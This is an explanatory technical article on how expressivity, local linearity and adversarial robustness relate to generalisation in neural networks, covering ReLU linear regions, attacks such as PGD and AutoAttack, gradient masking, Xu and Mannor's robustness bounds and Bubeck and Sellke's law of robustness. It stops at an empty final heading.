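# How expressivity and local linearity bear on robustness and generalisation in neural networks

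## What expressivity, local linearity, robustness and generalisation mean for a network

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable parameters. It takes an input such as an image, written as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the parameters until the answers fit a set of labelled examples. A useful network should generalise, which means doing about as well on new inputs as on the training examples. It should also be robust, which means keeping its answer when somebody changes the input slightly, even if they chose the change to cause an error. Networks often generalise without being robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that networks which classify ordinary images very well misclassify them after changes too small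 for a person to see.

Researchers have tried to trace robustness and generalisation back to the shape of the function a network computes. Expressivity is, roughly, how complicated that function is or could be. Local linearity is how closely the function follows a straight line (in many dimensions, a flat plane) around a given input. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) treat the connection as settled. They write that "both robustness and generalization are a function of the expressivity" of a deep network and of its local linearity, and cite five works for this claim.

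For expressivity, they cite two papers. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, derive a bound on generalisation from algorithmic robustness, the property that a learner's loss is nearly the same on a training sample and on any sample in the same cell of a fixed partition. This paper is an odd fit, since Xu and Mannor present their approach as an alternative to arguments from complexity. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, by Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), is a better fit because it examines how many parameters a network needs to be robust on unseen data.

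The other three citations are for local linearity. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) train networks whose loss is nearly linear around the training examples, then test them against adversarial attacks. In *POLICE*, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) give a method that forces a network to be exactly affine (linear plus a constant) on a region the user picks. They mention resistance to adversarial noise only as a possible application. Humayun, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) apply that method to robustness in *Provable Instance Specific Robustness via Linear Constraints* and measure the effect on one class of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Across these works, "expressivity" and "local linearity" refer to several different quantities, which can change in different directions.

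### Linear regions

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Each entry is a neuron, and its value before the activation function is its pre-activation. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces joined at zero. Adding or composing functions made of straight pieces gives another such function, so a ReLU network is piecewise affine however deep it is.

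A network with one input, one output and three hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

Below 0 all three neurons are off and f is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the neuron ReLU(x) is on, and the slope is 1. At 1 the neuron with weight −2 switches on and the slope becomes 1 − 2 = −1. At 2 the last neuron switches on, the slope becomes 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and f stays at 0. The graph is a tent of height 1 between 0 and 2, with kinks at 0, 1 and 2.

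The list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern of an input. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region, and on such a region the network computes one fixed affine function, Ax + b. For a network of L layers with a plain linear output, the slope matrix is

A = W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D_1 · W_1

where the W's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes one fixed affine function. Activation regions and linear regions can differ: a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero switches on and off without putting any kink in the output. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, assume that two activation regions whose patterns differ in one neuron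 never share a slope. This holds for all parameter settings outside a set of measure zero, and under it the two kinds of region coincide. The tent satisfies it, since neighbouring pieces all have different slopes.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give an exact formula for the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region. The distance is the smallest value, over all neurons, of the pre-activation's absolute value divided by the norm of its gradient. In the tent, every pre-activation has gradient 1, so the distance from x is the smallest of |x|, |x − 1| and |x − 2|.

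### Potential and realised expressivity

A network's architecture determines which functions it could compute, and training selects one of them. Potential expressivity is the range of functions the architecture allows, and realised expressivity is the complexity of the function that training produces.

The standard theoretical measure of potential expressivity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Consider all classifiers that output "yes" inside some interval of the line and "no" outside it. We can build each of them by shifting and stretching the tent and outputting "yes" wherever it exceeds half its height. These classifiers can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points yes, no, yes from left to right, so their VC dimension is 2. Li and colleagues' lower bounds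 apply to any class of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

Another measure of potential expressivity is the largest number of linear regions an architecture can produce. Hanin and Rolnick note that with a single input, this number is at most 2 to the power of the number of neurons, and that depth makes such exponential growth possible. For example, in f(2f(x)), where f is the tent function, the inner part 2f(x) rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the outer f traces one whole tent. The inner part then falls back to 0, and the outer f traces a second tent. Each further layer of three neurons doubles the number of tents, so ten layers, with 30 neurons in total, produce 512 tents. A single hidden layer of 30 neurons produces at most 31 linear pieces.

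Networks are unlikely to reach such numbers by chance. Setting all weights and biases to zero leaves a single region, whatever the architecture. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network removed most of its structure. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions along lines through the input space. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count stayed within a small constant factor of the number of neurons. Potential expressivity here is exponential in depth, but realised expressivity is far lower, so a theorem about one need not apply to the other.

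Realised expressivity also varies across the input space. Local complexity is the density of region boundaries near data. Humayun and colleagues count the boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of a data point, while Patel and Montúfar take the expected density under random noise in the biases. Humayun and colleagues describe their count as tied to the VC dimension. That connection is loose at best, because they study how the count changes during training, while the VC dimension is a property of the architecture and stays fixed.

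### Sensitivity and linearity error

The number of regions does not measure how steep the function is on each of them. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes with the input, measured by the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. Inside a linear region, the Jacobian is the slope matrix A. The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity globally, as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For the tent it is 1, although the sensitivity at x = 3 is 0.

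Local linearity needs a separate measure. Take the first-order approximation of a function g at x, that is, the straight line or plane that matches its value and slope there, and look for the point within distance ε where g departs furthest from it. The size of that departure is the local linearity error:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | g(x + δ) − g(x) − δ·∇g(x) |

For the tent at x = 0.5 with radius 0.4, the neighbourhood runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and contains no kink, so γ is 0. At x = 0.9 with radius 0.2, it runs from 0.7 to 1.1 and crosses the kink at 1. At the right-hand end, the straight line gives 1.1 but the true value is 0.9, so γ is 0.2.

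Multiplying f by 100 makes every slope 100 times as large but leaves the kinks at 0, 1 and 2, so the regions stay the same. A classifier that outputs "yes" when the function is above half its peak height also gives the same outputs as before.

| Quantity | f | 100f |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 4 | 4 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 100 |
| γ at x = 0.5, radius 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| γ at x = 0.9, radius 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
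| γ of the loss at x = 0.5, radius 0.4 | about 0.02 | about 19.3 |
| Inputs that get the answer "yes" | between 0.5 and 1.5 | between 0.5 and 1.5 |

Both functions are linear over the whole neighbourhood of x = 0.5, but moving x by 0.4 changes one by 0.4 and the other by 40, so a function with zero linearity error can have any sensitivity to its input.

Qin and colleagues apply γ to the loss, as in the table's row for the loss, rather than to the network's output. Their loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes and a correct answer of "yes" is log(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the score in favour of "yes"; in the table s is f − 0.5, or 100 times that. This loss is curved even where s is linear in x. The network can therefore have zero linearity error around an input while the loss has a large one, so "locally linear" in their sense is a different condition from "inside one linear region". They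 also prove that the change in loss under any perturbation δ within the radius is at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x), where ℓ is the loss. A small γ does not by itself limit the gradient term, though they argue that for standard losses, and under some approximations, γ bounds that term too.

Region counts make sense only when the activation function has straight pieces. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of ReLU, and Qin and colleagues use it because their regulariser requires a smooth loss. Replacing ReLU with softplus turns the tent into a rounded hump about 0.24 high, with no exactly linear regions. The Jacobian norm and γ apply unchanged to such networks. In the 2024 paper, Humayun and colleagues still count places where a neuron's pre-activation changes sign, and they apply this to networks with GeLU, another smooth activation. In those networks, the sign changes mark roughly where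 the function bends, but the function is not exactly affine between them.

### Generalisation and robustness as gaps and errors

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. A classifier can have a small gap and still be poor. For example, a network that gives the same answer to every input has a gap near zero and is completely stable under attack.

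Definitions of robust error avoid this problem by counting mistakes. Li and colleagues define the robust training error as the share of training examples for which some point within a fixed distance δ gets the wrong label. The robust test error is the probability that this happens for a new example. An ordinary mistake also counts as a robust mistake, because the unperturbed input is within distance δ of itself. The robust generalisation gap is the robust test error minus the robust training error. In practice it is large. Li and colleagues point to methods that reach nearly 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but still have a large robust test error.

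Robust error depends on the distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, and this need not be a boundary between linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick propose the typical distance to a region boundary as a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, reasoning that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. The tent classifier has a counterexample at x = 0.6, where the nearest kink is 0.4 away but the answer changes at 0.5, only 0.1 away and in the middle of a linear region. The heuristic may still work on average for real networks, but the definition of a linear region does not guarantee it.

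### Attacks, and why they overestimate robustness

Finding the worst point around an image exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers run an attack, which searches within an allowed radius for a point the network gets wrong. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack can miss misclassified points that exist, and it falls as the attack gets stronger. Qin and colleagues measured one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, letting each pixel change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Its adversarial accuracy was 56.76% under a weak attack, 53.96% under a strong one and 48.79% under the strongest.

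The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of the common attacks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)). This in effect treats the loss as linear across the whole neighbourhood. Suppose the tent classifier receives x = 1.8, whose correct answer is "no", and the attacker may move it by up to 1.4. At 1.8 the loss rises towards the left, so the full step skips the entire "yes" interval and lands at 0.4, where the answer is "no" again.

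Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, whenever a step leaves the allowed neighbourhood, moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. Starting from 1.8 with steps of 0.2, it finds an adversarial input at 1.4 in two steps. PGD can also get stuck. At x = 2.2, with an allowance of 0.8, there are adversarial inputs between 1.4 and 1.5, but the tent is flat at 2.2, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Attackers therefore restart PGD from random points in the neighbourhood. Here a random start has a three in eight chance of landing on the sloping part, and the chance that ten restarts all miss it is about one in a hundred. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

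The problem at x = 2.2 is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the gradients don't help to find them. Multiplying a classifier's scores by a constant can also cause gradient masking, even though it leaves every decision unchanged. For example, at x = 0.9 the function 100f gives a score of 100 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 40 in favour of the correct answer, "yes". The probability of "yes" then differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this probability to 1, so a gradient computed from it is exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved almost nothing. When they divided the network's scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate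 estimate of the network's robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network, so masked gradients do not stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to assess more than 120 defence models.

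Masking was common before such tests existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences from one machine learning conference, seven of which relied on masking. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some had gradients that vanished or exploded in very deep computations. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several warning signs, including an attack without gradients that outperforms an attack with them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring it directly. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that shows none of the five standard symptoms but still owes its apparent robustness mainly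 to masked gradients.

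## Xu and Mannor's proof that robust learners generalise

Xu and Mannor's work, the older of the two that Humayun and colleagues cite for expressivity, proves a theorem about learning algorithms of every kind. Its examples include neural networks and support vector machines. Xu and Mannor start from the idea that if a trained function's loss on a new sample is always close to its loss on nearby training samples, then the training loss is a good guide to the loss on new data, as long as the training samples cover the space in roughly the right proportions.

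### The definition and the theorem

A sample is an input together with its label. Before looking at any data, divide the space of all possible samples into K cells that do not overlap. Then train on n samples, and write ℓ(z) for the trained function's loss on a sample z. The learner is (K, ε(s))-robust if, for every training sample sᵢ and every z in the same cell as sᵢ,

|ℓ(sᵢ) − ℓ(z)| ≤ ε(s)

The number K is set by the partition and does not depend on the training set s, while ε may depend on s. Cells that contain no training sample impose no condition.

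K and ε both depend on the choice of cells, as shown by the tent classifier, which answers "yes" between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 2 and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cutting this range at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gives four intervals, so with two labels K is 8. The answer is constant on each interval, so ε is 0. Cutting the range into five intervals of width 0.4 gives K = 10, but the answer changes inside the intervals from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 1.2 to 1.6. A single training sample in either of these raises ε to 1, its maximum.

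For the theorem, suppose the training samples come independently from one distribution and the loss lies between 0 and M. Then, for any δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε(s) + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

The left-hand side is the size of the generalisation gap. On the right, ε(s) measures how much the loss varies within cells. The square-root term, including its factor M, accounts for not knowing how likely each cell is. We call this the counting term.

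### The proof

Let pᵢ be the probability that a new sample falls in cell i, nᵢ the number of training samples there, and aᵢ the average loss of new samples in that cell. The expected loss is then Σ pᵢaᵢ. To compare it with the training loss, Xu and Mannor use an intermediate quantity, Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ, which is what the expected loss would be if new samples fell into the cells in the same proportions as the training samples.

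The intermediate quantity and the training loss both give each cell the weight nᵢ/n, so they can differ only in the losses within cells. By robustness, a training sample's loss is within ε(s) of the loss of every sample in its cell, and therefore of their average, aᵢ. The intermediate quantity and the training loss therefore differ by at most ε(s).

Between the intermediate quantity and the expected loss, the aᵢ are the same and the weights differ. No aᵢ exceeds M, so the difference is at most M·Σ|pᵢ − nᵢ/n|. A standard result, the Bretagnolle-Huber-Carol inequality, limits this sum:

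P( Σ|pᵢ − nᵢ/n| ≥ λ ) ≤ 2^K · exp(−nλ²/2)

The factor 2^K is the number of ways to pick a set of cells. For any one set, the share of training samples in it exceeds its true probability by λ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nλ²/2). The deviations sum to twice the largest excess over all sets, so adding up the 2^K failure probabilities bounds the probability that this sum reaches λ. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for λ gives the counting term.

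This last step depends on the trained function only through the upper bound M. A proof based on VC dimension needs a guarantee that holds for every function the learner might have picked, whereas this proof needs one that holds for every set of cells, so the class of functions can be as rich as one likes. However, the cells must be fixed before sampling. Otherwise, someone could draw a tiny cell around each training sample, and these cells would contain all of the training data but almost none of the probability.

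### How large the bound is

If the inputs lie in a unit square divided into cells of side 0.1, and there are two labels, then there are 100 cells and K = 200. For n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the counting term is √((277.3 + 6.0)/10,000), or about 0.17. This is a usable guarantee if ε is small. Making ε smaller usually requires smaller cells, and cells of side 0.05 raise K to 800 and the counting term to 0.33.

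In ten dimensions, cells of side 0.1 give K = 2×10¹⁰. With the same 10,000 samples, the counting term is about 1,665, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 28 billion samples.

Larger cells do not solve the problem, because they increase ε. Suppose that, for samples with the same label, the loss changes by at most c times the distance between them. Cells of side r then give ε = c·r, while their number grows as r^(−d) in d dimensions. Balancing the two terms of the bound makes r proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), and the bound shrinks at the same rate. Halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten.

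### Margins

Xu and Mannor's first example is the closest to adversarial robustness. A classifier has margin γ if it gives every point within distance γ of a training input the same answer as that input. Xu and Mannor divide the input space into pieces at most γ across, then split each piece into two cells, one for each label. A new sample in the same cell as a training sample has the same label and gets the same answer, so its loss is the same and ε is 0. The number of cells, K, is twice the covering number, which is the fewest balls of radius γ/2 that cover the input space.

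In the unit square, cells of side 0.1 are about 0.141 across, so if training produces a classifier with margin 0.15, its generalisation gap is at most 0.17 with 95% confidence. A corollary allows the cells to be chosen after seeing the margin. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K(K+1)/δ), which here raises the counting term only from 0.168 to 0.174. If 500 of the 10,000 training samples lie too close to the decision boundary, the bound still applies but grows by their share, 0.05.

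The theorem holds for any bounded loss, so it covers the robust error that Li and colleagues use as well as ordinary error. If an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.1 and the margin on the training inputs is 0.25, every point the attacker can reach from anywhere in a training sample's cell still gets that sample's answer. The robust loss is therefore constant on the cell, and the robust generalisation gap is also at most 0.17. The large robust gaps seen on CIFAR-10 do not contradict this, because its images have 3,072 dimensions, which makes the counting term extremely large.

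### Feed-forward networks

For networks, Xu and Mannor use the absolute difference between output and target as the loss. They assume that the activation function has Lipschitz constant at most β, and that the absolute values of the weights coming into any neuron add up to at most α. If no input coordinate changes by more than γ, then no neuron in the first layer changes by more than αβγ. Each further layer multiplies this bound by αβ, so after d layers the output changes by at most (αβ)^d·γ. Their main text gives this bound as ε, but the lemma in their appendix gives (1 + (αβ)^d)·γ, which is correct when the target can also vary within a cell.

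Xu and Mannor point out that the number of hidden neurons does not appear in the formula, and that this agrees with a 1998 result by Peter Bartlett in which the size of the weights mattered more than the number of units. Width can still have an indirect effect, since more incoming weights add up to a larger α unless each one shrinks. Depth appears as an exponent, so with ReLU (β = 1), ten layers with α = 2 give an ε of about 102 for γ = 0.1.

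Multiplying worst cases layer by layer also overstates the sensitivity of a given network. In the tent, the output weights 1, −2 and 1 have absolute sum 4, so α = 4 and two layers give a limit of 16, but the tent's true Lipschitz constant is 1. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) cites earlier work showing that such products can reach the order of 10⁴⁰ for VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights.

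### Networks that generalise but fail under attack

The theorem shows that robustness is sufficient for generalisation, but not that it is necessary. Xu and Mannor therefore weaken the definition, and prove that a learner generalises if and only if it is weakly robust. A learner is weakly robust if, for each n, there is a collection of possible test sets of n samples such that, as n grows, a fresh test set falls in the collection with probability approaching 1, and the highest average loss on any test set in the collection is, in the limit, no higher than the training loss.

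If the learner is weakly robust, the average loss on a fresh test set is almost always near or below the training loss, and the rare exceptions add at most M times their small probability to the expected loss. If the learner is not weakly robust, then for infinitely many n the average loss on a fresh test set is well above the training loss with some fixed probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is close to the expected loss for large n, so the expected loss is also well above the training loss.

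Weak robustness is thus close to a restatement of generalisation. It concerns averages over whole test sets, and excludes unlikely test sets, so it places no condition on the neighbourhood of any single input. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct answer is always "no". A ReLU network with a thousand narrow tents can output "yes" on a thousand evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide. It is wrong on 0.1% of new inputs. A learner that returned this network whatever the training data would generalise and be weakly robust. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.0005 can always cause an error, and any partition into intervals wider than 0.001 gives ε = 1. Xu and Mannor's results are therefore consistent with a network that is highly accurate on new images but fails almost every time it is attacked.

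### Reducing the dependence on K

Xu and Mannor left open whether a bound could use a partition adapted to the training set. The factor √K resisted improvement for over a decade. One paper claimed a better inequality for cell counts in 2017, but others later refuted it and showed that √K is unavoidable for the worst distribution. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, get around this by letting the bound depend on the data. They keep the partition fixed and count T, the number of cells that contain at least one training sample. Their counting term is

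ζ·( (√2 + 1)·√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n )

where ζ is the largest loss of the function that training actually produced. K now appears only inside a logarithm.

The empty cells are the hard part of the proof, because bounding their probabilities one by one reintroduces √K. Kawaguchi and colleagues instead use the fact that all the cell probabilities add up to 1, so a lower bound on the total probability of the occupied cells gives an upper bound on the total for the empty ones, however many there are. They also show that if the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, T grows only about as fast as a power of ln n and does not depend on K.

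In the ten-dimensional example, with ζ = 1, the new counting term is below 1 if the 10,000 samples occupy at most 38 of the 20 billion cells. Data packed into a few tight clusters could meet this condition, whereas the old counting term would exceed 1 even for such data. In the unit square, if all 100 squares contain samples and each has a single label, T is 100 and the new counting term is 0.90, which is worse than the 0.17 from the original theorem.

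Kawaguchi and colleagues compared K with T on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image sets, using cells of side 0.1, and found that T was far smaller. The bound is still uninformative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels and ten labels, so K is 10⁷⁸⁵. At δ = 0.05 and ζ = 1, the counting term is below 1 only if the images occupy three cells or fewer, but they occupy at least ten because images with different labels are in different cells.

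They also projected the images onto three random directions and divided up the projected space, which reduced K to 100 and T to below 30. They conclude that their bound is tighter here as well. However, with T = 30 and a largest loss of 1 in both formulas, the new counting term is 0.16 and the old one is 0.05. The new term is smaller only when T is 1 or 2. Projection also puts very different images into the same cell, which tends to make ε large. The experiments compare only the cell counts and do not evaluate the full bound for a trained network.

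### Replacing the worst cell with an average

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, ε is 1 whenever a cell contains both a correctly classified training sample and a misclassified point, and the bound is then useless. Than and colleagues prove that if the classes overlap, meaning that inputs arbitrarily close together can have different labels, this happens for every finite partition, even with the best possible classifier.

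Their remedy is to give each cell its own value εᵢ, the largest loss difference between a training sample in cell i and any other point there, and to weight it by the cell's share of the training data. In place of ε(s), the bound then has

Σ (nᵢ/n)·εᵢ

A second version replaces the largest difference in each cell with the average difference. A third drops the training loss and uses the average loss aᵢ in each occupied cell. All of them apply to one trained network, so they need no assumption about the learning algorithm.

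Than and colleagues evaluated these bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They formed 10,000 cells around randomly chosen validation images and set δ = 0.01. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound is informative only if it is below 1.

| Network | Measured error | Bound with a single ε | Largest difference per cell | Average difference per cell | Average loss per cell |
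|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (V1) | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.229 | 1.400 | 1.398 | 0.681 | 0.518 |
| Swin Transformer B (V2) | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Giving each cell its own worst case barely changes the bound, which means that nearly every occupied cell contains both right and wrong answers. Averaging brings the bound below 1 for all 20 networks, but the averages come from 50,000 validation images, and Than and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates may not match the true values. If nobody used those images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to them without any cells, and it puts ResNet18's true error below 0.31 with 99% confidence, compared with 0.625 in the table. The cell-based bounds are therefore more interesting as an explanation of generalisation than as a measure of it.

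Their CIFAR-10 results show the trade-off between small cells and few cells in a real network. For a ResNet18 with 94.2% accuracy and δ = 0.01:

| Cells (K) | Training error plus largest differences | Counting term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 2.58 |

The total exceeds 1 in every row. The drop to 0.28 may also be partly an artefact, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 validation images, so a partition into 10,000 cells leaves about one image per cell to estimate the worst case.

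Than and colleagues suggest that a network can be open to attack in a few small areas and still generalise, which fits the example of the thousand narrow tents. They also take the large worst-case values as a sign that these networks are vulnerable. Those values are weaker evidence than they seem, because a cell that holds over a hundred different photographs is far wider than the tiny changes an attacker makes.

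### What the theorem has to do with expressivity

The proof supports Xu and Mannor's claim to offer an alternative to complexity arguments. K is the number of cells into which the sample space is divided, so it is the same for a network with ten neurons as for one with ten million, and it does not change during training.

One of Xu and Mannor's examples does tie K to expressivity. A majority-vote classifier divides the input space into fixed cells and gives each cell the most common label among its training samples. With K cells, its VC dimension is K, and Xu and Mannor show that it is (2K, 0)-robust. The linear regions of a ReLU network also divide its input space, but they depend on the training data, so they cannot serve as the cells in the theorem. Using them would require extending the theorem to adaptive partitions, which Xu and Mannor left as an open problem.

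The other route is through ε, which the number of linear regions does not determine, because rescaling a network's output can change ε while leaving the regions as they are. Than and colleagues show that εᵢ is at most the width of the cell times the loss's Lipschitz constant within it. For a ReLU network and a loss that changes no faster than the output, that constant is at most the network's steepest slope among the linear regions that intersect the cell.

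A bound that uses the number of regions would also need a limit on how much the slope can change from one region to the next. Suppose the slope at a training input has norm g, a straight line from that input to any other point of the cell crosses at most m region boundaries, and each crossing changes the slope by at most b. The slope along the line then has norm at most g + mb, and the output changes by at most (g + mb) times the width of the cell. With limits on g and b, a low density of boundaries near the data would give a small ε, which would link realised expressivity to generalisation. Linking potential expressivity to generalisation would still need a theorem on how small ε can be when a network of a given size fits its training data.

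## The number of parameters needed to fit data smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit on how smooth a model of a given size can be once it fits its training data. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions so closely that it must have matched part of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p). This law of robustness, as they call it, uses the number of parameters to measure potential expressivity and the Lipschitz constant to measure smoothness. It does not involve linear regions or γ.

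Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, fitting them while keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension. For images, that is thousands of times as many. They offer this as a partial explanation for the very large networks used in practice.

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proposed that such a network with k neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k) to fit typical data. The network has about kd parameters, so this bound agrees with √(nd/p). A bounded Lipschitz constant would then require about one neuron per example, while one neuron per d examples is enough for fitting alone. They proved the conjecture when n is close to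 d, and for polynomial activations of degree q when n is close to d^q. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proves it for networks with bounded weights.

### The conditions

The law requires noisy labels. Let g(x) be the average label of inputs at x, and σ² the average squared distance of labels from g(x). Then g has a mean squared error of about σ² on the training set. The law applies to functions whose training error is at most σ² − ε for some positive ε, and a function can reach this error only by fitting some of the noise. Without noise, the labels might come from a smooth function that a small model can represent, in which case no lower bound of this kind would hold.

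The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of the inputs. For a constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0 must satisfy

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfy this with c = 1. Their length is close to 1, and in 3,072 dimensions each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Isoperimetry implies that any function with L = 1, not just a single coordinate, has at most a 4 in 10 million chance of differing from its mean by 0.1 or more. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes also satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem allows mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.

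The parameters must lie in a set of diameter W, and moving them by a distance r must change the output at any input by at most J·r. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class with training error at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε / (σ√(Cc))) · √( nd / (p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) )

where C is a universal constant. This form also requires d to be large compared with cL²σ²/ε², but Bubeck and Sellke can drop that requirement at the cost of a factor σ. W and J appear only inside a logarithm, so they can grow polynomially with n and d without much effect.

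Bubeck and Sellke use squared error. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) extends their technique to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

### The argument

In the simplest case, each label is a coin flip, +1 or −1, unrelated to the input. Fix a function f before drawing any data. To fit the data, f must equal 1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the rest. If the mean of f is 0 or less, an output of 1 is at least 1 away from the mean, so by isoperimetry each input labelled +1 has probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)) of getting the right output. If the mean is positive, the same bound holds for the inputs labelled −1. The inputs are independent, so the probability that f fits them all is at most exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

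A model can choose among many functions after seeing the data. For a class of N functions, the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities) gives

P( some function in the class fits ) ≤ N·exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd / log N).

A network with adjustable weights can represent infinitely many functions, but a finite set of them can approximate the rest. Bubeck and Sellke choose finitely many parameter settings so that every other setting is within ε/(8J) of a chosen one. Each function the network can represent is then within ε/8 of a function in the finite set at every input, and the two functions' mean squared errors differ by at most ε/2. The number of settings needed, N, is at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p. The logarithm of this bound is p times a slowly growing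 factor, and ignoring that factor and replacing log N with p gives √(nd/p).

For labels that are only partly noise, write zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ) for the noise in label i. Expanding the squared error shows that, except on unusual samples, a function with training error at most σ² − ε must have

(1/n)·Σ f(xᵢ)zᵢ ≥ ε/4

The outputs of f must correlate with the noise. By isoperimetry, a fixed function deviates from its mean by about L/√d. Averaging over n examples with independent noise reduces the correlation from these deviations to about L/√(nd). The mean of f contributes little, because the noise averages to nearly zero. The probability that the correlation reaches ε/4 is therefore exponentially small in ε²nd/L², and the union bound finishes the proof as before.

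### The size of the bound

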